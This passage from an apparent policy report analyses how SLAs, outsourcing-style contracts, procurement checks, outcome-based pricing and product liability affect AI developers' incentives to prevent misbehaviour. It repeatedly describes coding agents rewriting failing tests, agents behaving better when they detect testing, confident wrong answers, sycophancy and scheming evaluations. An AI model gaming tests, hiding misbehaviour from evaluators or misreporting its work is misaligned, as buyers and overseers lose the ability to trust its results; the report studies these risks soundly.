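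In the simplest version of the model, the builder finds an hour of either kind of work equally burdensome and will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to spend all their time on the measured task. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. In a more general version, and assuming that the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for an extra unit of measured work is

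B₁ + kB₂.

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and k is the change in unmeasured work when the worker does one more unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of either kind of work is worth $100. If an extra hour of measured work takes half an hour from unmeasured work, k is −0.5 and the best reward is $50 an hour. If the tasks help each other and the extra hour adds half an hour of unmeasured work, k is 0.5 and the best reward is $150 an hour.

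*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) suggests that this problem contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but managers find it hard to check whether staff follow every safety rule. A short delay in repairing a backup system may also seem to carry little risk.

Uptime and safety can compete for engineers and computing capacity at an AI developer. A safety filter can also slow a model down. Suppose a filter that checks each sentence before releasing it cut GPT-5.5 from 55 tokens a second to 45. OpenAI would miss its speed target and might owe credits. Without the filter, it would owe nothing under the SLA for the harmful answers it let through. Google's speed target, which covers some Gemini 2.5 models, allows more time for safety checks. Google times a reply from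 the first visible token to the last, so a check that runs before the reply starts doesn't count against the target.

Even so, SLAs probably don't draw much effort away from safety. A developer can hire more people and give reliability and safety to separate teams, as Holmström and Milgrom recommend when one task is much easier to measure than another. Some work also serves both purposes. Releasing a new version gradually, with a quick way to withdraw it, limits the damage from both crashes and misaligned behaviour. Google's credits never exceed half a month's charges, so fear of losing customers is probably a stronger reason than the credits to prevent long outages.

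### Contracts modelled on outsourcing

Companies already outsource work such as payroll and customer support to firms whose staff they don't supervise. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, proposes adapting those outsourcing contracts for AI agents. The contract would define the agent's authority. For example, a support agent might be allowed to offer a home visit but not a refund, and might need a person's approval for some decisions. The seller would warrant that the agent stays within its authority and might cover third parties' claims if it doesn't. That coverage could exclude harm caused by the customer's bad data or configuration, or by actions the customer's staff approved.

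A warranty like this could cover the coding agent that rewrites a failing test. If the contract prohibited the agent from editing tests, the customer could point to a specific breach and wouldn't have to argue about what the documentation implied. Mayer Brown would also require the seller to log the agent's decisions and let the customer audit them, which would help prove the breach.

Outsourcing contracts also set targets for the quality of the work. Mayer Brown's examples include processing 99% of invoices correctly and receiving complaints about fewer than 1% of the agent's actions. A company that handles 100,000 invoices a month could have 1,000 errors without a breach, and a payment to a fraudster would count the same as a misspelt address. Complaints would rarely reveal sycophancy. The warranty about authority would do more to prevent serious misbehaviour than either target.

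A quality target can even leave the customer worse off if credits are the sole remedy for missing it. Under the usual cap, the company that pays $1.2 million a year could recover up to that amount towards $3 million of repairs. If the agent's errors instead counted as a missed target with a 25% credit on the monthly bill, the company would get $25,000. Mayer Brown notes that sellers may welcome performance targets because the targets help them define what they owe for poor work.

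The logs might affect a developer's incentives more than the credits. If a flaw affected 100 such customers, credits of half a month's fees would total $5 million, well below the $25 million at which the developer in the first section's example starts to spend on safety. Losing all 100 customers would cost the developer $120 million a year. With a 20% chance of detection and no legal payment, its expected loss from a failure is $24 million, so it spends nothing on safety. If logs raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss would be $60 million and the developer would spend $4.4 million on safety, which would cut the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 8.3%.

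Other lawyers suggest more direct controls. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes terms that let the customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the seller disagrees, and set a deadline for the seller to retrain the model after a serious problem. A seller that developed the model could meet that deadline, but one that built its agent on another company's model may be able to change only the agent's instructions and permissions.

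Few standard contracts seem to include such terms. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) reports that contracts for off-the-shelf agents typically promise only availability, and that outsourcing-style protections are uncommon in them. Large buyers may have better terms in confidential agreements. The law firms also sell services, so their articles are better evidence of what lawyers ask for than of what sellers accept.

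Sellers have reasonable grounds to resist. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) deals with integrators, the firms that connect agents to a company's systems. An agent's behaviour may depend on the company's data, unwritten rules and changes to a model that the integrator doesn't control. The integrator's fees may also be small compared with the harm an agent could cause. Mayer Brown suggests giving more of the risk to whoever controls the relevant decision, much as Priest argued about warranties.

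Faegre Drinker suggests another way to make a seller responsible, which is to have the seller run the agent and sell the finished work. A company would then buy processed invoices instead of an invoice-processing agent, and the seller would have to correct any mistakes, whether a person or a model made them.

### Paying for each resolved task

Some sellers of customer-service agents already charge by result. Intercom charges $0.99 each time its agent, Fin, resolves a customer's question. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore charges when a frustrated customer gives up silently. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation to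 ask for more help.

Suppose a shopper asks about returning a faulty kettle, and Fin wrongly replies that the deadline has passed. If the shopper believes this and leaves, Intercom earns 99 cents. If Fin instead replies that it can't answer and transfers the shopper to a person, Intercom usually earns nothing. If Intercom trained or adjusted Fin only to resolve more conversations, Fin could give confident wrong answers more often.

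The economics of measured and unmeasured work applies more strongly here than to uptime, because the seller's revenue depends on the measured result. Holmström describes a version in which a worker can raise the measure by doing useful work or by manipulating the measure. At Wells Fargo, for example, some branch managers met sales targets by opening accounts without customers' knowledge. In Holmström's version, the employer should pay less than the full value of each measured result, because a stronger reward also encourages more manipulation.

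Intercom has gone further for some large customers. Faughnan's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* says the company will pay $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of a customer's conversations. To qualify, the customer must join a special programme and have more than 250,000 conversations a month. At that volume and the list price, a 65% resolution rate would cost about $161,000 a month, so the payment is worth about six months' fees, compared with half a month's for Google's largest credit. The guarantee shows that a seller will risk a substantial sum on an agent's performance when the results can be counted automatically. But the guarantee also gives Intercom another reason to keep conversations away from human staff.

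Intercom's competitor Zendesk uses a stricter test. According to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, Zendesk charges only when its own AI evaluation model has verified that the agent resolved the problem. Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and checks that the answer was relevant. IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents* (2025) gives a starting price of $1.50 per resolution. Zendesk's check should remove some of the silent failures that Intercom would charge for, but a relevant answer can still be false. Zendesk also earns money whenever its own model verifies a resolution.

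### What a behavioural target needs

A buyer that wanted an SLA for misaligned behaviour would first need to define a violation in terms that can be tested. For example, a violation could be changing or deleting a record outside an agreed list without a logged approval. A promise that "the agent will act safely" is too vague to test. The parties also have to decide whether to count violations per task or per action. Counting per task prevents an agent from lowering its violation rate by splitting the same work into more actions. An agent that breaks the rule in 10 of 10,000 actions has a per-action rate of 0.1%, but it could halve that rate by splitting the work into 20,000 actions.

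The parties then need an agreed sample. Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests based on statistical performance, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Suppose the target is a violation rate below 0.1% and the agent completes n independent trials without a violation. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, this chance must be at most 5%:

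0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The buyer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a violation. A target of 0.01% would need about 30,000. If the agent commits one violation, the buyer needs about 4,740 trials to test for 0.1%. The trials should also resemble the agent's real work, since 3,000 copies of one easy task would reveal little about the rest. The support-agent company Fini (2024) offers 90 days free if its agent resolves fewer than 90% of eligible queries. To qualify, a customer must give the agent at least 100,000 interactions, far more than any of these tests requires.

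A seller could reasonably object that a good agent would often fail a test that allows no violations.

| Agent's true violation rate | Chance of passing 2,995 trials without a violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

An agent that broke the rules half as often as the target allowed would fail the test 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few violations would be fairer to the seller but cost more. If a person needed ten minutes to check each task, even 3,000 trials would take 500 hours.

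The result applies only to the version the parties tested. A new model, or new instructions and permissions for the old one, could change how often the agent breaks the rules. OpenAI's Scale Tier customers buy access to one fixed version of a model, which makes it easier to rely on earlier tests. But developers eventually retire old versions. On the Google forum, a customer asked what would happen to specially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash models after the retirement date of 20 October 2026. Keeping an old version can also be dangerous, because the customer may miss a correction in the new one.

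Mayer Brown recommends that the customer and the integrator jointly manage important changes to models, instructions and permissions, and record the model version in the logs. The contract should also specify who can restore the earlier version if the new one causes problems. Morgan Lewis describes running an agent in "shadow mode", where it processes real tasks without affecting live decisions. A company with 500 suitable tasks a day could collect 3,000 trials of a new version in six days. But shadow mode might miss failures that appear only when the agent receives the results of its own actions.

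Someone also has to judge whether each trial was clean. If the judge misses half of all violations, 3,000 apparently clean trials show only that the true rate is below about 0.2%. An AI judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean trials would produce about 15 false alarms in 3,000, so a person would have to review whatever it flagged. The seller has a reason to choose a lenient judge and the buyer a strict one. An independent judge could work for both if it had access to the full logs and the parties had first tested it on cases with known answers.

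### Gaming a behavioural target

A seller could pass the test without making its agent safer. It might train the agent on the test tasks, or the agent might detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual. Buyers can reduce both problems by keeping the tasks secret and checking random samples of live work. A seller could also repeat the test until the agent passed, so the contract should count every trial. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

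An agent can also avoid violations by handing every difficult task to a person. It will rarely exceed its authority, but the customer will have paid for an agent that handles only the easy work. The parties could also set a minimum completion rate, though a demanding one would push the agent back towards taking risks. Gaps in the logs can hide violations, so the contract could treat a missing record as a violation.

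The seller could also draft the rules so that almost nothing breaks them. If the contract lets a coding agent edit any file it considers relevant, the agent can rewrite a failing test without violating the contract. Buyers could cheat too, by giving the agent contradictory instructions or choosing tasks likely to make it exceed its permissions, in order to collect credits. Larger credits would make this more profitable, which is a reason to keep them modest and not to award them for violations that the customer's own instructions caused.

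## What business and government buyers check before they sign

If a buyer finds a dangerous flaw in a model and refuses to sign, the developer loses a sale before the flaw has hurt anyone. Checks before signing can therefore give developers a reason to make models safer, even when later harm would be hard to notice or trace. This only works if the checks would reveal bad behaviour, and buyers will probably start with their usual software checks, which mostly cover security.

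Suppose a bank wants to buy a coding agent for $1.2 million a year. It might make these checks, roughly in this order.

| Check | What the bank learns | Does it test the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The seller's own answers about security, data and AI policies | No |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the seller's security controls work | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the seller has a system for managing AI risks | No |
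| AIUC-1 certificate | Whether an agent has certain safeguards and withstands attacks | Partly |
| System card | What the developer found when it tested the model | Yes, but the developer chooses the tests |
| Pilot | How the agent handles the bank's own tasks | Yes |
| Audit right | Whether the seller keeps its promises after signing, mostly about security and data | Rarely |
| Renewal test | Whether a new version behaves as well as the old one | Yes |

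### Certificates and audit reports

Sellers hire outside auditors and share the results so that they don't have to answer the same security questions for every customer. In the US the usual document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and sometimes over privacy, confidentiality or availability. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. Anthropic offers its Type II reports through an online compliance centre for customers' security, legal and procurement teams. The bank might learn from one that departing employees lose their access promptly, but not whether the agent rewrites failing tests, because the auditor doesn't give the agent code to repair.

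ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, deals specifically with AI. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and acts on what it finds. The standard sets no maximum rate of deception or cheating, so two companies could hold the same certificate while their models misbehaved at very different rates. The certificate could still help, because managers will find it harder to ignore a risk they have had to write down and assign to someone.

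AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does involve testing. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, certification combines an audit of the company's controls with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. The compliance firm Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Companies can also apply to BSI, the British standards body, for its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies display a trustmark in its public registry.

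arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a website about software quality, cautions that the standard is the commercial project of one small company. Venture investors fund that company, and a business that wants the certificate pays for its own audit. Both facts favour a test that most applicants can pass. Insurance pushes the other way, because an insurer that certifies bad agents and then covers them will lose money on claims. The tests themselves may also miss some misbehaviour. A tester might hide an instruction in a document to see whether the agent leaks customer data, and the agent could resist every such attack but still tamper with tests when nobody is attacking it.

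### Trying the model

The bank is more likely to read about test tampering in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, risks and test results. Outside groups run some of the tests. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes the firm's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6, which tested for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that the user didn't set). Anyone can read the results of these misalignment tests for free, but developers decide what goes into their cards, and the developer's test environment won't match the bank's code, tools and permissions.

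*Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (National Law Review, 2026) advises buyers to pilot a system on safe data before using it live, reserve the right to test it with deliberate attacks, and agree in advance which results would stop the purchase. It treats a vendor's refusal to run a pilot as a warning sign.

A pilot is much more likely to reveal frequent failures than rare ones. If the agent tampers with a test in one task out of 50, a pilot of 200 tasks has a 98% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in one task out of 1,000, the chance is 18%. Someone at the bank also has to notice the changed test, which is unlikely if the bank judges the pilot by the share of tests that pass.

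After signing, the bank may have a right to audit the seller. The National Law Review article recommends audits of security and data practices, along with a duty to tell the customer about model updates and safety incidents. A developer with thousands of customers won't want each of them to send auditors, so it will often offer its SOC 2 report instead, which the bank already read before signing.

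Renewal is a better opportunity, because by then the bank has a year of real tasks to test with, but it may have to act quickly. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave them 61 days to test a replacement (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tool to shut down on 30 November too, so a company that relied on that tool would have had to rebuild its tests during the same two months. Zava advises negotiating a period when both the old model and its successor are available, and having the test cases ready before it starts.

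### Outside assessors

A bank can't see from a pilot how a developer trains its models or monitors them internally, but a few outside organisations now have access to this information. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

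Both large developers have since given assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

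These reports can correct a buyer's impression even when the evidence stays secret. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

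The bank shouldn't treat an assessor as its own inspector. METR can publish its findings, but it can't order changes the way a bank examiner can. Its reviews have concentrated on catastrophic risks, and a model that poses little catastrophic risk could still corrupt a billing system. If publication is delayed, a bank that signs before then won't have the findings. A large buyer could ask the developer to share redacted material under a confidentiality agreement.

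### Rules that make buyers ask

The main American rules came from a political argument about bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turns the order into purchasing requirements. An agency must ask for the model's acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The big developers publish most of this anyway.

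An agency that wants more can ask for test results on honesty, accuracy and bias, and for the vendor's standing instructions to the model. OMB advises agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor won't correct a problem. The order's definition of truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty, so these rules could expose some deception and sycophancy. However, Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

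The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It isn't binding for national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the guidance as mostly templates that purchasing staff can adapt to the risk of each contract.

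The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, has gone further with an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can run its own automated tests of a model for truthfulness, bias, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use at any time. Zava adds that the contractor must make best efforts to let the government test the system its staff actually use. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. For agents, it must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded.

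The contractor must also report any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful within seven days of identifying the change. A contractor that never tests a new version for weaker guardrails might have nothing to report. This gives contractors a reason not to test, the same perverse incentive that Shavell found in the negligence rule. The government's right to run its own tests partly solves this problem, but only if agencies have the staff to run them.

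For now the clause is a deviation from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, which would apply it to many more sellers.

European public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems, and cover topics including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They are voluntary, and buyers still need an ordinary contract to cover price and liability.

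Banks face stricter rules about all their suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. In guidance issued in 2023, US regulators also said they expect banks to investigate suppliers before signing and monitor them afterwards. Both give a bank's risk managers a reason to demand information, but neither sets a test for reward hacking or deception, so the managers have to know what to ask.

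The demand also spreads along supply chains. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how African companies may receive questionnaires and audit clauses from European customers even where the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly apply to them. Those companies may be unable to answer because their own AI vendors withhold information, citing security or intellectual property.

### Small buyers and shared checks

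Sellers grant more rights to the buyers whose business they most need. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pressing for audit rights and performance warranties. Sellers resist some of these demands but have begun to make concessions where AI does critical work. Small companies usually have to accept the standard terms.

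A small company can have little bargaining power with either its buyer or its supplier. Commenting on a draft of the GSA clause, the law firm Baker Botts imagined a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The draft would have made the company responsible for its AI developer's compliance, even though it had bought access under online terms that it couldn't negotiate. GSA softened this duty in the final clause, which requires best efforts in vetting and overseeing subcontractors. If another company controls a model's retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor.

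GSA had to compromise. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the summer draft. In the final version, the contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that answers factually. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor owes at most 25% of the affected order's value towards the cost of removing the system. The government also gained something, because the final version drops the earlier draft's rule that it could suspend a model only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

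A buyer's threat to walk away is also weaker when there are few suppliers. If the bank rejects one coding agent because it tampered with tests, it may have only two or three comparable alternatives, and those may tamper with tests too. The threat works best when a rival's agent does noticeably better on the same test.

Buyers also have a reason to leave the testing to each other. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $400,000 and would save each of 100 customers an average of $50,000 in losses. Together they would save $5 million, but no single customer would pay $400,000 to save $50,000. Each may also assume that a larger company has already tested the model. A certificate means buyers don't each have to pay for the same test, but sellers then pay for it and have some say in who performs it.

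The incentive calculation shows how much a developer's behaviour could depend on whether buyers share what they find. The developer in the earlier example had 100 customers paying $1.2 million each, and it spent nothing on safety because it faced only a 20% chance of detection and no legal payment. If some customers now test before they renew, each test has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw, and a customer that learns of the flaw leaves.

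| Who tests | Expected cost of a flaw to the developer | Best safety spending | Yearly chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $24 million | $0 | 20% |
| 20 customers, who keep the results to themselves | $33.6 million | $1.5 million | 14.9% |
| One customer, who tells all the others | $72 million | $5.3 million | 6.9% |

One shared test gives the developer a stronger safety incentive than 20 private ones, because a bad result could lose it every customer at once. The example generously assumes that they would all leave, but the shared test would still have more effect if only some did. Customers could pay jointly for a test and agree to share the results. The government could also publish the results of the tests it runs under the GSA clause, which would help small companies that could never negotiate the right to run their own.

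### Buyers who want fewer constraints or a lower price

A buyer may also want a developer to remove restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and it refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic challenged the government in court.

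A model that refuses to help with surveillance because Anthropic trained it to refuse is doing what its developer wanted, so the dispute wasn't about misaligned behaviour. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that elected officials and the law, not a supplier's private policy, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. But the people under surveillance aren't parties to the contract, so a restriction that the seller insists on may be one of the few protections they have.

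The dispute shows that a developer can lose business by being cautious as well as by being careless. Suppose a restriction costs nothing to build but loses the developer a contract worth $50 million in profit. A developer that cared only about money would drop the restriction unless doing so would cost it more than $50 million elsewhere, for example through lawsuits or losing other customers. Anthropic may have expected such losses, or it may have acted on conviction.

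GSA proposed extending the same demand to civilian agencies, then dropped it. The first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. GSA had withdrawn both provisions by June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* explain. The revised clause instead requires contractors to report weakened guardrails, although another part of the government punished a developer that same year for keeping its restrictions.

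Other buyers care mostly about price. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. They consider this trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

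A company that downloads a free model often has no contract with the developer and pays it nothing, so the developer's potential legal payments and lost business are close to zero, at least for that customer. SOC 2 reports on the developer also become mostly irrelevant, because the company's data can stay on its own computers. In some respects the company is better off, because it can test the model as much as it likes without asking permission, retrain it to remove unwanted behaviour, and keep a version that works for as long as it wants. A company with a capable engineering team could learn more about its model's behaviour than an OpenAI customer knows about OpenAI's, but one that chose the model only to save money probably won't pay for that work.

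Federal rules treat these models unevenly. OMB doesn't require agencies to apply its memo to models they get under a free open-source licence, though it tells them to do their own checks before use. Under the GSA clause, prime contractors needn't pass down foreign-control requirements for models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exemption doesn't cover models with only published weights. The distinction makes sense for a buyer worried about hidden behaviour, who can look for the cause in the training data, but few agencies are likely to have the expertise.

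### What a consumer knows before signing up

Someone signing up for Claude Pro sees a price, a description of the features and a link to the terms. They can read the same system card the bank reads, but it is long and technical, and few people will open it. They have no questionnaire to send and no audit rights, and they probably have no use for the SOC 2 report that Anthropic provides for procurement teams.

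Consumers can use the free version of the app as a pilot, and they can cancel a paid subscription after a month, while the bank may have committed for a year. A free trial will quickly show whether the app is slow or writes badly, but it is a poor test for sycophancy, because sycophancy tends to please the person running the trial. The bank can compare the agent's work with answers it knows to be correct, whereas a person asking about chest pain or a tax problem usually asks because they don't know the answer.

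Consumers can benefit when a business's checks lead the developer to retrain the shared model. But a bank has little reason to test how a model talks to a lonely teenager, and the GSA clause gives the government the right to test only the systems it buys.

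## Consumer injury claims, product liability and public enforcement

A consumer can't audit a developer or negotiate its terms, but can sue if a chatbot's answers lead to an injury. Injury claims belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which applies whether or not the two sides have a contract. In the earlier example, a company that lost $30 million to a model's misbehaviour could recover at most $1.2 million under its contract. If a student died after following a chatbot's advice, the family could claim for its whole loss, even if the student had used the free version. The legal payment, L, can therefore be larger for one injured consumer than for a big business customer, if the claim succeeds.

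### What an injured user must prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A company normally owes a duty to the people it expects to use its product, but chatbot makers still dispute this. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the lack of a legal duty among the defences of Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters.

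A product liability claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A user suing over a chatbot would usually have to show a defect in its design or warnings. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential 1998 guide for American judges, the test for a defective design is whether the seller could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Hyperdimensional's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that this test weighs risks against benefits. The test is therefore closer to negligence than to strict liability, under which a seller is liable however careful it was.

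California, where families have filed most of the suits against OpenAI, makes it easier to prove a design defect. A user there can do so by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, the user can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

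Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines also allege OpenAI already had a safer design, because it blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that the technology was unavailable. It could still argue that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a suicidal user, whose messages may resemble those of a novelist or a worried friend. Ending the conversation could also leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to.

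A court comparing a product with and without a safety filter would need to estimate both the harm the filter prevents and the harm it causes. Suppose the filter prevented ten deaths a year and interrupted two million harmless conversations. If each interruption cost $5 and each life was worth $13 million, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety rules, the filter would prevent $130 million of harm a year at a cost of $10 million. But if the interruptions also led ten people in crisis each year to give up on getting help and die, the filter would save no lives overall.

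California also holds manufacturers liable for failing to warn of risks that they knew about or that experts could have known about at the time. A developer that avoids testing for sycophancy can therefore still be held liable, but the injured user has to prove that experts knew of the risk or could have discovered it.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose 100 of every million people on a drug stop taking it and end up in hospital, and a sycophantic chatbot raises the number to 150. Its sycophancy has put 50 more people in hospital, but each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot was responsible. Courts usually require more than 50%, so on these figures alone all 150 could lose.

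A saved conversation can greatly strengthen the evidence linking a chatbot to an injury. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If the logs match these allegations, a jury won't have to rely on statistics, but it will still have to decide whether the user would have done the same without the advice.

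Claims over a suicide face another difficulty, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse to die by suicide.

Death and physical injury clearly count as damage. Many states make it harder to claim for psychological harm without a physical injury, and American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. A bank whose AI agent corrupts its billing records therefore can't use product liability to recover more than the cap in its contract allows.

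### When the terms of use fail as a defence

In the mid-twentieth century, American courts stopped enforcing disclaimers against people injured by physical products. Under the Third Restatement, neither a disclaimer nor a liability cap defeats a valid product claim for personal injury. A $240 cap would therefore probably give OpenAI little protection in a product claim over a death. It might give more in a negligence claim over a service, because courts sometimes enforce gym and ski resort waivers of ordinary negligence claims. This gives OpenAI a reason to describe ChatGPT in its court filings as a "software based service", a phrase highlighted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Even for a service, California won't enforce a term that excuses fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law.

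In California, people under 18 can cancel most contracts, including any liability cap or arbitration clause in them. Companies may still try to enforce those terms. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her case into arbitration. She said the company had argued that the terms her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

When a user dies, California generally lets the relatives bring a wrongful-death claim in court because they never agreed to arbitration. But Texas holds relatives to the user's arbitration clause. The estate can bring a separate claim for what the user suffered before dying, though the user's arbitration agreement may cover that claim.

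State attorneys general aren't bound by a user's arbitration clause, because they sue on behalf of the public and never signed it. The US Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about a federal agency in 2002. The class-action waivers and batching rules that discourage small claims therefore don't affect public enforcement.

A developer can still use disclaimers as evidence of what people knew. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him to another user. OpenAI argued that its terms warned users about invented facts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Thyagarajan, 2025), partly because a reader who had seen such warnings would not have taken the statements as fact. That argument would be much weaker against a 14-year-old, or against someone whose delusions the chatbot had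 encouraged.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that Character.AI had designed the app to manipulate users, with characters that posed as real people.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that software is not a product. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia had complained about both. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that some of her allegations concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, while others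 concerned design choices.

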